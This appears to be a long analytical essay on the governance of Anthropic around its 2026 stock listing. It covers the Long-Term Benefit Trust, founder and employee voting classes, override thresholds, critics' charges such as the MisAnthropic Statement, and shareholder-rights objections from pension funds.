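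- Nobody with a motive to weaken the Trust can easily gather the votes for an override.
- Investors and suppliers cannot get through contracts, credit or the supply of chips what their shares do not give them.
- The founders remain committed to the mission, since the Class F share protects their judgement whether it is good or bad.
- Serious conflicts between safety and revenue are rare, and the board recognises one when it comes.

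## The case that the safeguards are too weak

Critics of Anthropic's safeguards tend to argue both that the trustees lack power, because others can overrule or abolish the Trust, and that the trustees have power but do not use it. Better trustees could change a great deal, but only if the Trust has power that its current trustees are not using.

### Whether stockholders could undo the Trust

The claim that the trustees lack power goes back to May 2024, when the public knew of no director the Trust had elected. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, examined the three public descriptions of the Trust and found that none gave the size of the supermajority stockholders would need to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders therefore could not tell how hard it would be to use this failsafe. Stein-Perlman suggested that if Amazon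 and Google held a large fraction of the shares, investors who cared mainly about profit might reach the threshold easily.

Stockholders might not even have to vote to influence the Trust, because trustees who know that stockholders can abolish it have a reason not to provoke them. Anthropic's defenders argue that directors will behave better because the trustees could remove them. If so, the possibility of abolition should also influence how trustees behave.

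Anthropic announced the election of Jay Kreps within days of the post. One reader suspected that the company was trying to head off criticism, but Stein-Perlman thought the timing was a coincidence. After more details came out, Stein-Perlman no longer cared about seeing the funding milestones but still worried about investors' power over the Trust.

Critics have since changed their view of who might overrule the trustees. As late as June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported the same worry about investors, this time from Harvard legal scholars. Amazon and Google now hold Class N shares, which have no general votes, so that worry is weaker unless the override rules count those shares anyway. After reading the October 2026 filing, Mowshowitz instead said that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

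That is more awkward for Anthropic's defenders, because the Trust's independence matters most when the trustees disagree with the company's own leaders. Suppose the trustees want to hold back a model and the founders want to release it. If the employees side with the founders, the two groups can remove the obstacle. If the employees side with the trustees, the founders would have to find the votes elsewhere. On this reading, the Trust binds the founders only as long as enough of their own staff want it to. (Speed would matter too, since the trustees might be able to replace three directors before anyone could organise a vote.)

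### Terms that outsiders could not read

Stein-Perlman could think of only one reason why publishing the Trust agreement would hurt Anthropic much, which was that the terms might be weak and look bad. As a smaller step, Stein-Perlman suggested letting an auditor read the agreement and publish an impression of it.

Secrecy is weaker evidence of a weak Trust than it may seem, because private companies rarely publish their agreements with investors and lawyers often keep documents confidential out of habit. But Anthropic cites the Trust as a reason to believe that it can put safety ahead of profit, so it is fair to ask for evidence. Ozzie Gooen, replying to Stein-Perlman, argued that few boards and similar bodies are very effective and that outsiders often can't tell which ones are. Gooen would therefore expect any such body to be mediocre, especially in a crisis, until there was a good deal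 of evidence to the contrary, and would not give the company the benefit of the doubt just because that evidence is hard to provide.

Outsiders cannot compare versions of the Trust agreement as they can with Anthropic's charter, because the Trust does not have to file anything publicly. Stein-Perlman obtained several versions of the charter from the state of Delaware and shared them online. In February 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) compared them and noticed that the purpose clause had changed. The 2021 version committed the company to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and the later ones, up to 2024, committed it to humanity's long-term benefit.

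Yet the Trust agreement probably contains the override. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let other shareholders overrule the trustees, and concluded that the procedure for dismantling the Trust must be in the Trust's own documents. On October 7, 2026, loops called on Anthropic to publish both the Trust agreement and the Voting Agreement immediately, arguing that the public has an interest in knowing who controls increasingly capable AI models. loops expected that the stock market listing might make the documents public anyway, and did not think a delay of a month or two would be so bad.

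Neither writer asked for the Trust to have unlimited power. Stein-Perlman accepted that other groups should perhaps be able to step in if the Trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, and objected only to the secrecy.

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, made a broader attack in November 2025, arguing that the Trust and the board were weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that Anthropic's leaders had quietly walked back earlier commitments. Samin concluded that people considering jobs at Anthropic should treat it much like any other AI company. One objection was that "untrustworthy", Samin's word for the company, is too broad a judgment to check. Some of Samin's charges concern what Anthropic's leaders said and did, and could be true even if the Trust were very strong on paper.

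### Trustees who may not want a fight

Mowshowitz doubts that the Trust is an AI safety body, but he expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left and the Class F share has lapsed. If he is right, the trustees' understanding of AI risk will matter more than it does now, when founders who have thought about the subject for years can outvote everyone else in the general vote.

Stein-Perlman had a similar worry by the end of May 2024. The two trustees Stein-Perlman regarded as AI safety experts, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left, and the Trust had not yet replaced them. The Trust was also choosing directors from outside the field, and it continued to do so. Kreps, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan all made their careers in business or government.

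A director who has run a large company may find it easier than a researcher would to say "no" to a chief executive, and can ask experts about the science. But that director may not recognise a technical warning that the managers have reason to play down.

The law gives the trustees little reason to be bold, because they are more likely to be sued for doing too much than for doing too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects the job. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has no beneficiaries, so enforcement is left to Anthropic itself and its long-standing stockholders. Stockholders might well sue trustees who harmed the company, but they would presumably not sue trustees who let it do something unsafe and profitable.

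The chapter also raises doubts about the trustees' one-year terms. Research on foundation-owned companies suggests that they do well when the foundation's directors think of themselves almost as owners, and trustees who serve for a year at a time may never think that way. Trustees can serve more than one term, though, so the problem depends on how long they stay.

A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that Anthropic's safety policy at the time promised the Trust enough oversight to spot violations, in addition to its power to elect directors. Stein-Perlman thought this was nice but much less important than board seats. Trustees who learn of a violation still have to get the board to act on it.

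Giving power to a mission's guardians can also do harm. In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard compare Anthropic and OpenAI with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. They argue that self-appointed guardians at Ben & Jerry's hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, giving the trustees more power would not be enough to make Anthropic safer.

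### How profit could wear the mission down

On November 10, 2026, Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing with Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*. Part of their discussion was about what would make a commitment to safety last when it is in sharp tension with profit. Some legal scholars think such commitments usually don't last, even when nobody sets out to break them.

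Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call this process "amoral drift". In their theory, it starts with the threat of a takeover. A bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise profits by dropping the company's social commitments. Many shareholders would rather keep those commitments, but each knows that their own few shares will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. A shareholder owns 100 shares worth $80 each, and a bidder offers $100 a share, for a gain of $2,000. The shareholder would give up $50,000 to stop the sale if the decision were theirs alone. But if their shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth only five cents to them, so they take the $2,000. The company's directors can predict this, so they drop the commitments themselves before a bidder appears. Hart and Zingales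 think many directors would drift from the commitments even without a bidder, because they wrongly believe that the law obliges them to maximise the value of the shares.

The proposed remedies are protective terms in the charter, shares with unequal votes, and an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic now has some version of all three: its public benefit purpose, the Class F share and the Trust. A hostile bidder could not take over the board just by buying shares, so mission drift through a hostile takeover looks mostly ruled out.

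*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these remedies guard against the wrong people. AI companies depend unusually heavily on scarce researchers and on the computing power of big technology companies, and they have given both groups stock. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit because they own equity, and they can press for it without voting because the company needs them. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days.

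Anthropic has superstakeholders of both kinds. Amazon and Google own large stakes in the company and supply it with computing power. Its employees hold stock that the listing has made easier to value and, in time, to sell. If Mowshowitz is right about the override, employees have formal power over the Trust as well as the power to quit.

Drift may not be inevitable. Many of Anthropic's employees may have joined because of its mission, and some act on their worries. In September, Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that a researcher had quit in alarm at what he had seen in three years at the company. But one resignation is weak evidence about the people who stayed, and if the worried ones leave, the rest may well be keener on growth. Companies owned by foundations, more common in Europe, are better evidence. Studies have found them fairly profitable, and some scholars think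 they are better at holding to a mission, though opinions differ on how long this lasts.

The theory also has no timetable for drift, so a company that has kept its commitments for ten years might not have drifted yet. A more specific version would predict that Anthropic makes fewer costly decisions for the sake of safety as its employees' stock becomes more valuable, a prediction outsiders could at least try to check.

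### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Hart signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. According to the signers, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power".

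The signers include:

- the Nobel laureate in physics Sheldon Glashow and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award;
- the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford;
- the legal scholars Laurence Tribe, Lawrence Lessig and Katharina Pistor;
- AI safety advocates such as Max Tegmark, Nate Soares and Samin;
- Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

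The statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that the signers seldom agree but share a fear of a company that has come to see its own supremacy as good for everyone (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). The range of signers makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but they may want quite different things from Anthropic, and a few, such as the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, have AI companies of their own.

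The organisers were more specific in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin lists three charges from it: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, that in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Mowshowitz had already made a point similar to the first charge about the October filing, describing self-improvement as the core of the business plan. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in the filing that it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement.

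Anthropic appears not to have replied publicly to the statement. A month earlier, it had defended some of its lobbying after the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said that the draft turned ideas Anthropic had promoted for months into legislative language, and did not include everything the company would ultimately want in law. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it.

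The signers do not mention the Trust, the board or Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, so their charges bear on the safeguards only indirectly. If Anthropic did behave recklessly, the safeguards did not prevent it, but the trustees may have been unable to stop it or may never have tried.

### Evidence that would refute each claim

Publishing the override rules could do much to refute the claim that the trustees lack power, provided the rules showed that the founders, employees and largest investors could not easily gather the votes for an override, and the Voting Agreement left the trustees free to choose directors. It would be even stronger evidence if the trustees prevailed in an open dispute, for example by removing a director whom the founders wanted to keep, and the Trust kept its powers afterwards. Appointments that everyone welcomes are much weaker evidence, because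 even a powerless Trust could make them.

Anthropic or the trustees could refute the claim that the trustees are passive only by showing that the trustees had changed something. The trustees might have asked for information that the company had not offered, refused to re-elect a director who ignored a warning, or elected directors who then delayed a model. Most of this would happen in private, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that it never happens. The trustees could publish examples in a short annual report without revealing commercial secrets.

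The clearest sign of passivity so far, though a small one, is that in October 2026 loops was still urging the Trust to fill the seat Kreps had left in May. Electing directors is the one power everyone agrees the Trust has. Even in this case, the critics' two claims are hard to tell apart, because the unpublished Voting Agreement might have limited whom the trustees could choose.

The trustees may also have looked at Anthropic's most disputed decisions and agreed with them. They could believe, as the founders do, that a safety-minded company has to stay at the front of the field to do any good. The critics would then be objecting to the company's strategy, not to trustees who lacked power or failed to act. Outsiders could find out only if the trustees explained their reasoning about a particular decision, such as the February 2026 decision to drop the commitments to pause.

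## The case that the structure shields managers from shareholders

Safety critics worry that Anthropic's leaders could overrule the trustees, while investor advocates worry that those leaders can spend shareholders' money without having to answer for it. Shareholders who think a chief executive is wasting their money can ordinarily elect directors who will appoint someone else. Anthropic deliberately set up its structure so that its shareholders can't. Its leaders had never had extra votes, but in August 2026 The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was preparing to give its founders some, to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure.

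### What an unhappy shareholder can do

Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that holders of the public's Class A shares generally cannot affect any shareholder vote or board election, "regardless of how they vote". Only three of the seven board seats are on the ballot, and the founders hold about 55% of the general vote. A director they supported would win by about ten points even if every other shareholder voted against.

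Suppose investors come to believe that Anthropic is ordering far too many chips. They have a few options:

- They can nominate their own candidates for the three seats, or put forward a proposal on spending. The founders can defeat either, since their majority covers shareholder proposals generally, as KSL reports.
- They can hope that someone with other plans makes a bid for the company. The bidder would need the founders' votes and would then still face the Trust's directors.
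- They can sue the directors, though public benefit status gives the directors a better defence.
- They can sell their shares.

Outside investors may not have the deciding votes even on the limited matters where the founders might lack a majority. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic planned for its special employee stock to provide tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues.

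Selling needs nobody's agreement. If enough investors do it, the share price falls, which hurts employees and makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing stock. But Anthropic may not need to issue stock for some time. Its cash in October and the proceeds of its November share sales add up to nearly $250 billion before fees. (Its computing commitments are large enough that it may have to come back to investors eventually.)

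Shareholders may need a lot of patience in the meantime. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report of November 18, describes Anthropic as likely to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the market. The company had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but most of its computing bills are still to come. If its shareholders lost patience after a few years, they could only sell their shares, whereas shareholders with ordinary votes could replace the board.

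The founders would also bear only a small part of the cost of a mistake. They own about a tenth of the company, so if managers spent $10 billion on a project that earned nothing, the founders would lose about $1 billion and the other shareholders about $9 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their motive to avoid waste as well as their motive to seek profit. Once they have given those shares away, their combined loss on the same project would be about $200 million, or less than $30 million each on fortunes of several billion.

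### Controlled company status

Nasdaq ordinarily requires most directors of a listed company to be independent, meaning they don't work for the company or have other close ties to it. It also requires independent directors to handle executive pay and director nominations. A "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half of the votes for directors, is exempt from these rules. It must still have an independent audit committee to oversee its accounts.

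Anthropic qualifies for the exemptions through the Trust, and uses the one on nominations to seat Daniela Amodei on its Nominating and Governance Committee. Such committees usually recommend candidates for the seats that shareholders elect. If Anthropic's does, one founder can help pick the candidates for the three general seats, and the founders together can then elect them. The company may have little need for the other exemptions, since the two Amodeis were the only executives among its six directors in October.

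The Trust has no money in Anthropic, so the usual argument for exempting controlled companies does not apply to it. That argument is that a controlling shareholder, such as a founder with 60% of the stock, has good reason to choose competent directors because a bad board would hurt them more than anyone. Public shareholders have lost a protection because the company has a controller, but this controller lacks the financial incentive that is supposed to make up for the loss.

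### Pension funds and investor groups

The most prominent objection from an investor came from Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who oversees city workers' pension funds. BFM Bourse's *Le superviseur des fonds de pension des employés municipaux new-yorkais* puts the funds at $330 billion. On October 14, Levine wrote to Dario Amodei asking Anthropic to delay its listing. AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026) reports that Levine cited safety and security, and that Amodei had himself called for an industry-wide slowdown in developing the most advanced models. Wallstreetcn's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, citing CNBC, reports that Levine wanted Anthropic to respond fully and openly, before listing, to concerns the company itself had raised about safety, governance and development.

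The city had less than $10 million invested in Anthropic at the time, through private funds. This was about $3 of every $100,000 its pension funds manage, so Levine had little leverage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026) reported that Anthropic still opened talks with the comptroller within two days.

Levine renewed the warnings in early November, after the draft prospectus came out. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026), an Emirati newspaper report whose headline is about weakened shareholder rights, explains that the city's funds could become long-term investors after the listing, which is why Levine cared about protecting shareholders as well as about safety. The letter led to a conversation but did not delay the listing. Anthropic listed on November 19, five weeks after the first letter,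 and the founders kept their majority.

SOC Investment Group, an American shareholder advocacy group, also published a letter urging caution about the listing. It has previously urged Tesla investors to vote against directors and against a 2018 pay award. A similar campaign at Anthropic could embarrass the board, but it would need the support of enough founders to win.

Before the company published its filing, *Anthropic* (Rolfes, 2026), a June note for the data firm PitchBook, treated founder control and the Trust's status as open questions.

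The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large shareholders, has long opposed unequal voting rights and asked companies that go public with them to move to one vote per share within seven years. Anthropic's Class F share has no such deadline and could last for decades if enough of the founders stay.

Pension funds do not all have the same interests. Hornstein reported in October, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, that some of the biggest public plans could profit from the listing. A fund that already owned Anthropic through a venture capital firm had good reason to want the listing to go ahead, whatever it thought of the votes.

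### The record of companies with unequal votes

Investors have mostly been losing this argument. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's count that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, as did 41% of all companies that listed that year, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders with extra votes are now close to normal in technology, and investors who refused to own such companies would miss many of the ones they most want.

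In Ritter's figures, technology companies with several classes of stock had higher three-year returns than those with one, which doesn't help the investors' case either. If founder control regularly led to waste, these returns would probably show some sign of it, though the strength of the companies involved may hide the effect.

Three years is also a short time, and Anthropic's founders could hold their majority for far longer. A founder is probably at their best around the listing, when the strategy that made the company successful still fits the market. The danger for shareholders comes later, if the founder loses interest or judgement and nobody can replace them.

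The figures are even weaker evidence about the Trust. In most companies with unequal votes, the founders can elect the whole board but still own a good deal of stock, so they lose money when other shareholders do. Most of Anthropic's board seats belong to directors who answer to trustees who own no stock. Few if any of the companies in Ritter's data can have had such a board, so their returns may help investors judge the founders' three seats but not the Trust's four. Ben & Jerry's is a closer comparison in this respect, and Fried and Reiter argue that guardians of the mission hurt investors there, but it is a single company in a different industry.

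### Consent, disclosure and price

Anthropic's defenders can reply that shareholders agreed to the new structure. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking existing shareholders to approve it. The structure took effect, so they evidently approved it.

The investors did consent, but they had a strong reason to. A listing would let them sell their shares, and at the offer price Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, up from $380 billion when the Series G investors bought in. They lost little by giving up votes in a company whose shares they might soon sell. The people who bought their first shares in November had no say in the vote.

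Those buyers had been warned that Anthropic would not care only about profit. On the cover of its draft prospectus, the company called its structure "novel" and said who would hold the votes. According to Al Bayan, it also disclosed that it might slow or stop development if it concluded that the risks had outgrown the available safeguards. At the Nasdaq ceremony on November 19, Amodei said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of the company from the start, as quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

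Anthropic disclosed who holds the votes about as clearly as it could. It was less clear about how the managers would use them, if Mowshowitz is right that the filing played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An investor could know exactly who controls the company and still have little idea how much profit those people would give up.

Some shareholders will also own the stock without having chosen it. An index fund has to buy whatever its index contains, so once a major index includes Anthropic, many pension savers will hold the stock through such funds. They can't reject the terms by declining to buy, and their fund can't sell in protest.

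The price is perhaps the best evidence that investors accepted the terms. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the stock. Yet demand was strong enough for Anthropic to raise the price and the number of shares, and the banks running the sale fully exercised their option to buy more. Banks typically sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the market price then drops below the offer price, they can buy the shares back on the market and leave the option unused. Anthropic announced the full exercise on the second day of trading, which suggests that the price had not fallen below the offer price.

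Still, strong demand does not show that buyers liked the structure, since they may have put up with it to get a stake in a fast-growing AI company. Nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for with ordinary votes attached. The price might have been higher than $83, or lower if buyers trust these founders more than they trust each other.

### Why both complaints can be true

Even if shareholders have too little power over Anthropic, the Trust that protects its mission may not have much either, because power that shareholders give up can go to the founders. This happened with the outside investors' one board seat when the company listed, and the Trust gained nothing from that change.

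The two groups of critics object to some of the same arrangements, including Daniela Amodei's place on the nominating committee. It gives a founder influence over candidates for the shareholders' seats and over the one Trust seat that needs the committee's consent. Both groups would prefer an independent committee.

Vague goals also make managers harder to hold to account. Experts told Ortutay that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. An old worry in corporate law is that managers who answer to two groups end up accountable to neither. They can cite the mission to disappointed investors and the need for revenue to disappointed safety advocates.

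The critics would disagree about whether to give public shareholders more votes. As Levine's letter illustrates, some shareholders would use those votes to ask for more caution, since a pension fund invested across the whole economy has a lot to lose from an AI disaster. Others would surely push for faster growth, and safety critics have no reason to expect the cautious shareholders to win.

The Trust itself is the one protection investors have left. Its duty is to see that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, so the directors it elects could vote to dismiss a chief executive who was wasting money. But this protects investors only if the trustees are willing to confront the founders. They are unlikely to do that over an overpriced data centre if, as safety critics argue, they are too weak or too passive to do it over a dangerous model.

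## Who can overrule or abolish the Trust

Trustees who opposed the founders would risk losing their powers, which come from two documents. Anthropic's charter attaches four board seats to the Class T share, and an opponent could take those seats from the share by amending the charter. The trust agreement sets who the trustees are, what they may do with the share, and how the Trust can change or end. Amending it could put the share, with its seats, under different trustees.

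Until October 2026 outsiders could read only the charter, so the public argument about overrides was mostly about percentages in the charter.

### The failsafe of 2023

Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, described three ways to change the Trust. Ordinarily, the trustees would agree on a change with either the board or the stockholders. As a failsafe, a supermajority of stockholders could also make changes without the trustees. The required supermajority would rise over time, but the announcement did not specify its size. Morley and colleagues also counted three ways.

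Morley and colleagues also mentioned that stockholders have a separate right to *enforce* the trust agreement. AI Lab Watch at first said this sounded like an easy way to subvert the Trust. Its author later heard from an independent adviser that such rights are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules, but had not verified this. That reading is plausible, because stockholders who enforce an agreement can ask a court to hold the trustees to its terms but can't rewrite them.

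### 75%, then 85%

The first figures for the vote needed to change the charter's provisions on the Trust came from the copy that AI Lab Watch obtained in 2024. A change had to meet the "Transfer Approval Threshold", either with enough of all the general votes counted together or with separate approval from three groups of stockholders. Both routes became harder in November 2025, a year after the Trust gained the right to its third seat.

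| Way of reaching the threshold | Whose votes count | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single count | All stock with a general vote | 75% | 85% |
| Separate counts | Founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| | Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| | All other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |

The Series A figure fell very slightly, from a majority to exactly half. Neither non-voting preferred stock nor the Trust's own Class T stock counted towards any of these totals.

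The reported figures of 75% and 85% both come from the charter. AI Lab Watch considered the threshold "pretty low" before November 2025 but could not judge it after that without knowing who held the voting stock.

It is much less clear that these percentages were the failsafe. A change to the charter also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board, so once the Trust had filled three of five seats, its directors could have blocked any amendment. That hardly fits Anthropic's description of a power that stockholders could use on their own. AI Lab Watch noticed the mismatch and suggested that Anthropic might have meant the trust agreement. It also found a clause under which the company apparently could not take power away from the Trust as long as the Trust's Class T stock existed. Only the Trust could decide to convert that stock. AI Lab Watch thought this reading "seems crazy" and set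 it aside.

The 75% and 85% thresholds were probably an extra hurdle on top of the trustees' consent. According to loops, who read the charter as amended in September 2026, converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. Delaware law also gives a class of stock its own vote on any charter amendment that would worsen its special rights, whatever the charter provides. The thresholds would therefore have protected stockholders from a deal between the trustees and the company, without letting stockholders overrule the trustees.

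The failsafe is therefore probably in the trust agreement, as loops concluded. The agreement may have used the same percentages, since they rise over time as Anthropic described. If it did, we can use them to work out how hard an override would have been in February 2026.

### The votes at the time of Series G

Series G closed about three months after the higher thresholds took effect. The charter in force at the time falls between the two versions that AI Lab Watch and loops read. Both versions required supermajorities of several classes, so a rule close to the 85% one probably applied when the round closed.

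Under the single count, passing a change took 85% of the general vote and blocking one took just over 15%. The Series G investors received about 8.7% of the company's shares, so they could not have passed a change on their own.

Blocking is a closer question, because excluding non-voting stock raises everyone else's percentage. Zinner puts Amazon and Google's combined stake at 28% after the listing. If they already held that much non-voting stock in February, the Series G investors would have had about 12% of the vote. To pass 15%, more than two-fifths of the company's shares would have had to be non-voting. Unexercised employee stock options could have brought the non-voting portion near that level, but the investors would also have needed votes on all their shares and would have had to vote together.

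The founders were in a stronger position. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters report from August, put Dario Amodei's holding at about 2% of the company. If the other six founders each owned as much, together they held 14%, or about 19% of the vote on the same assumption about Amazon and Google. The share counts Lichtenberg took from the October filing suggest they held less in the months before the listing, nearer 11% of the company and 16% of the vote. Either share of the vote would have been enough to block a change, though 16% only just.

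The separate counts gave the founders a veto. Changing the Trust this way required the consent of the holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock. If the seven founders held equal amounts, six had to agree, so any two could block a change. A change also required the consent of the holders of half of the Series A stock, which dates from a 2021 round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on AI safety.

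The Series G investors were in the last group, the holders of the other voting preferred stock, and could have blocked a change if they held more than a quarter of that stock. They quite possibly did. Series F and G together made up about 15% of the company, and the Series G investors' share of the group's stock would have fallen below a quarter only if earlier rounds had added roughly another 20% of the company, all in voting stock.

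An investor who blocks an override protects the trustees. The fear in 2024 was that investors would gather the votes to abolish the Trust, but under these thresholds Series G gave its buyers no realistic way to do that. Even all the outside investors together would probably have failed if the founders had united against them, though they might well have succeeded with the founders' support.

If the change required amending the charter, 75% of the board also had to approve it. After Chris Liddell joined, the board had six directors, so five had to agree, including at least two of the three the Trust had elected. If the trustees learned of the plan in time, they could replace those directors.

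### What Anthropic published in October 2026

Anthropic published the trust agreement with its draft prospectus on October 26, 2026. Rijo lists "the trust and founder agreements" as the last two of the filing's 33 exhibits, numbered 99.1 and 99.2. The filing also included the new charter and bylaws.

This disclosure met the main demand that critics had made since 2024. It came nineteen days after loops had called for publication and four days after Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the Trust as opaque. The complaint was fair when both writers made it and throughout the period in which Anthropic raised its Series G and Series H money. The exact rules on amending the agreement, removing a trustee or dissolving the Trust are now available in Exhibit 99.1.

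The Trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz reported, but only indirectly, through the directors it chooses. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can also advise the company.

Zinner reports, citing the final prospectus, that the trustees normally appoint and reappoint one another by majority vote after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, with no limit on renewals. A trustee who loses the confidence of the others can therefore lose their seat when their one-year term ends, without anyone using an override. A group that won over three of the five trustees could also, in time, choose the rest.

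Some things are still not public:

- **The trust agreement as it stood at Series G.** The version that Anthropic filed came eight months after the round, when the company was already rearranging its votes for the listing. Unless the old failsafe survives in it unchanged, nobody outside can say exactly what the Series G investors agreed to.
- **The Voting Agreement.** loops worried that this contract might limit whom the trustees could elect. It does not appear by that name among the exhibits that Rijo describes, though these include a stockholders' agreement and an investors' rights agreement. Contracts of this kind usually end when a company lists, so the question may now matter only for judging the trustees' past appointments.
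- **Which Series G shares carried votes.** Some investors, particularly the strategic partners, may have bought non-voting preferred stock. That would make the percentages above too high.

Anthropic also blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and the revenue targets tied to some of Google's funding. The redactions Rijo describes concern business terms, not the Trust.

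### Founders and employees together

The listing changed who votes on overruling the Trust. Preferred stock disappeared, so the votes of Series A and later investors are no longer counted separately. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees have replaced those investors and can together overrule the Trust.

Employees have a say through their Class E shares. Popular AI describes the limited matters on which these shares vote as specified protections. That fits the tie-breaking role that Business Standard reported if Class E works as a second required approval. The founders have a majority of the general vote, but a few protected matters, including the Trust, also require the employees' agreement.

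If that is right, the founders can't abolish the Trust alone, and investors can't abolish it however many shares they buy. The law would not ordinarily require a vote of the strategic partners' Class N shares either, because a change to the Trust doesn't change those shares' rights.

| Group | Could it pass an override alone? | Could it block one? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders (Class F) | No, they need the employees | Yes, if four of the seven vote against |
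| Employees (Class E) | No, they need the founders | Yes, if enough of them refuse |
| Public shareholders (Class A) | No | Only if the founders are deadlocked |
| Strategic partners (Class N) | No | No |
| Trustees | No, but they can agree to a change with others | No, but they can try to replace directors first |

The number of employees needed to stop the founders depends on the majority that the agreement and the charter set. Half the Class E votes could stop them under a simple majority rule, but a third would be enough under a two-thirds rule, which would make the Trust a good deal safer.

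It also matters who the employees are when the vote comes. The founders hire and promote them, which is a reason to doubt that they are an independent check, but they may know more than any investor about what a model can do. Rijo adds that Class E stock disappears if its holder goes to work for a rival, so a researcher who quit in protest and joined a competing laboratory would lose the vote. One who left for a university might keep it, since a rule about rivals would be unnecessary if every departure ended the shares.

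The trustees might be able to act before an override is complete, because polling thousands of employees takes time and a public company would find it hard to keep such a vote secret. The three directors whom the trustees can replace on their own could not cancel the override, but with one more vote they could hold up the decision that caused the dispute. If an override also requires a charter amendment, Delaware law requires the board to propose it first, so the founders would need a board majority, which the Trust's directors might deny them.

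The trustees probably accepted this arrangement. The Information reported that Anthropic was seeking shareholders' approval in September, but under the charter at that time, the company seems to have also needed the Trust's consent for any change that reduced the powers of the Trust's share. Either the trustees agreed to let founders and employees overrule them, or the new override was no worse for them than the old one and so did not need their consent. The second is quite possible, since investors and founders could already overrule them by vote.

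### When the founders disagree

The founders vote as a bloc only if a majority of those still in Founder LLC agree. If they deadlock, their Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose this rule applies to votes on abolishing the Trust, and three founders want to abolish it, three want to keep it and one abstains. If the Class A holders split 60 to 40 in favour of abolition, the founders' votes split the same way and the general vote goes against the Trust. Only the employees could then save it. To be sure of protecting the Trust, the founders who support it need four votes for keeping it.

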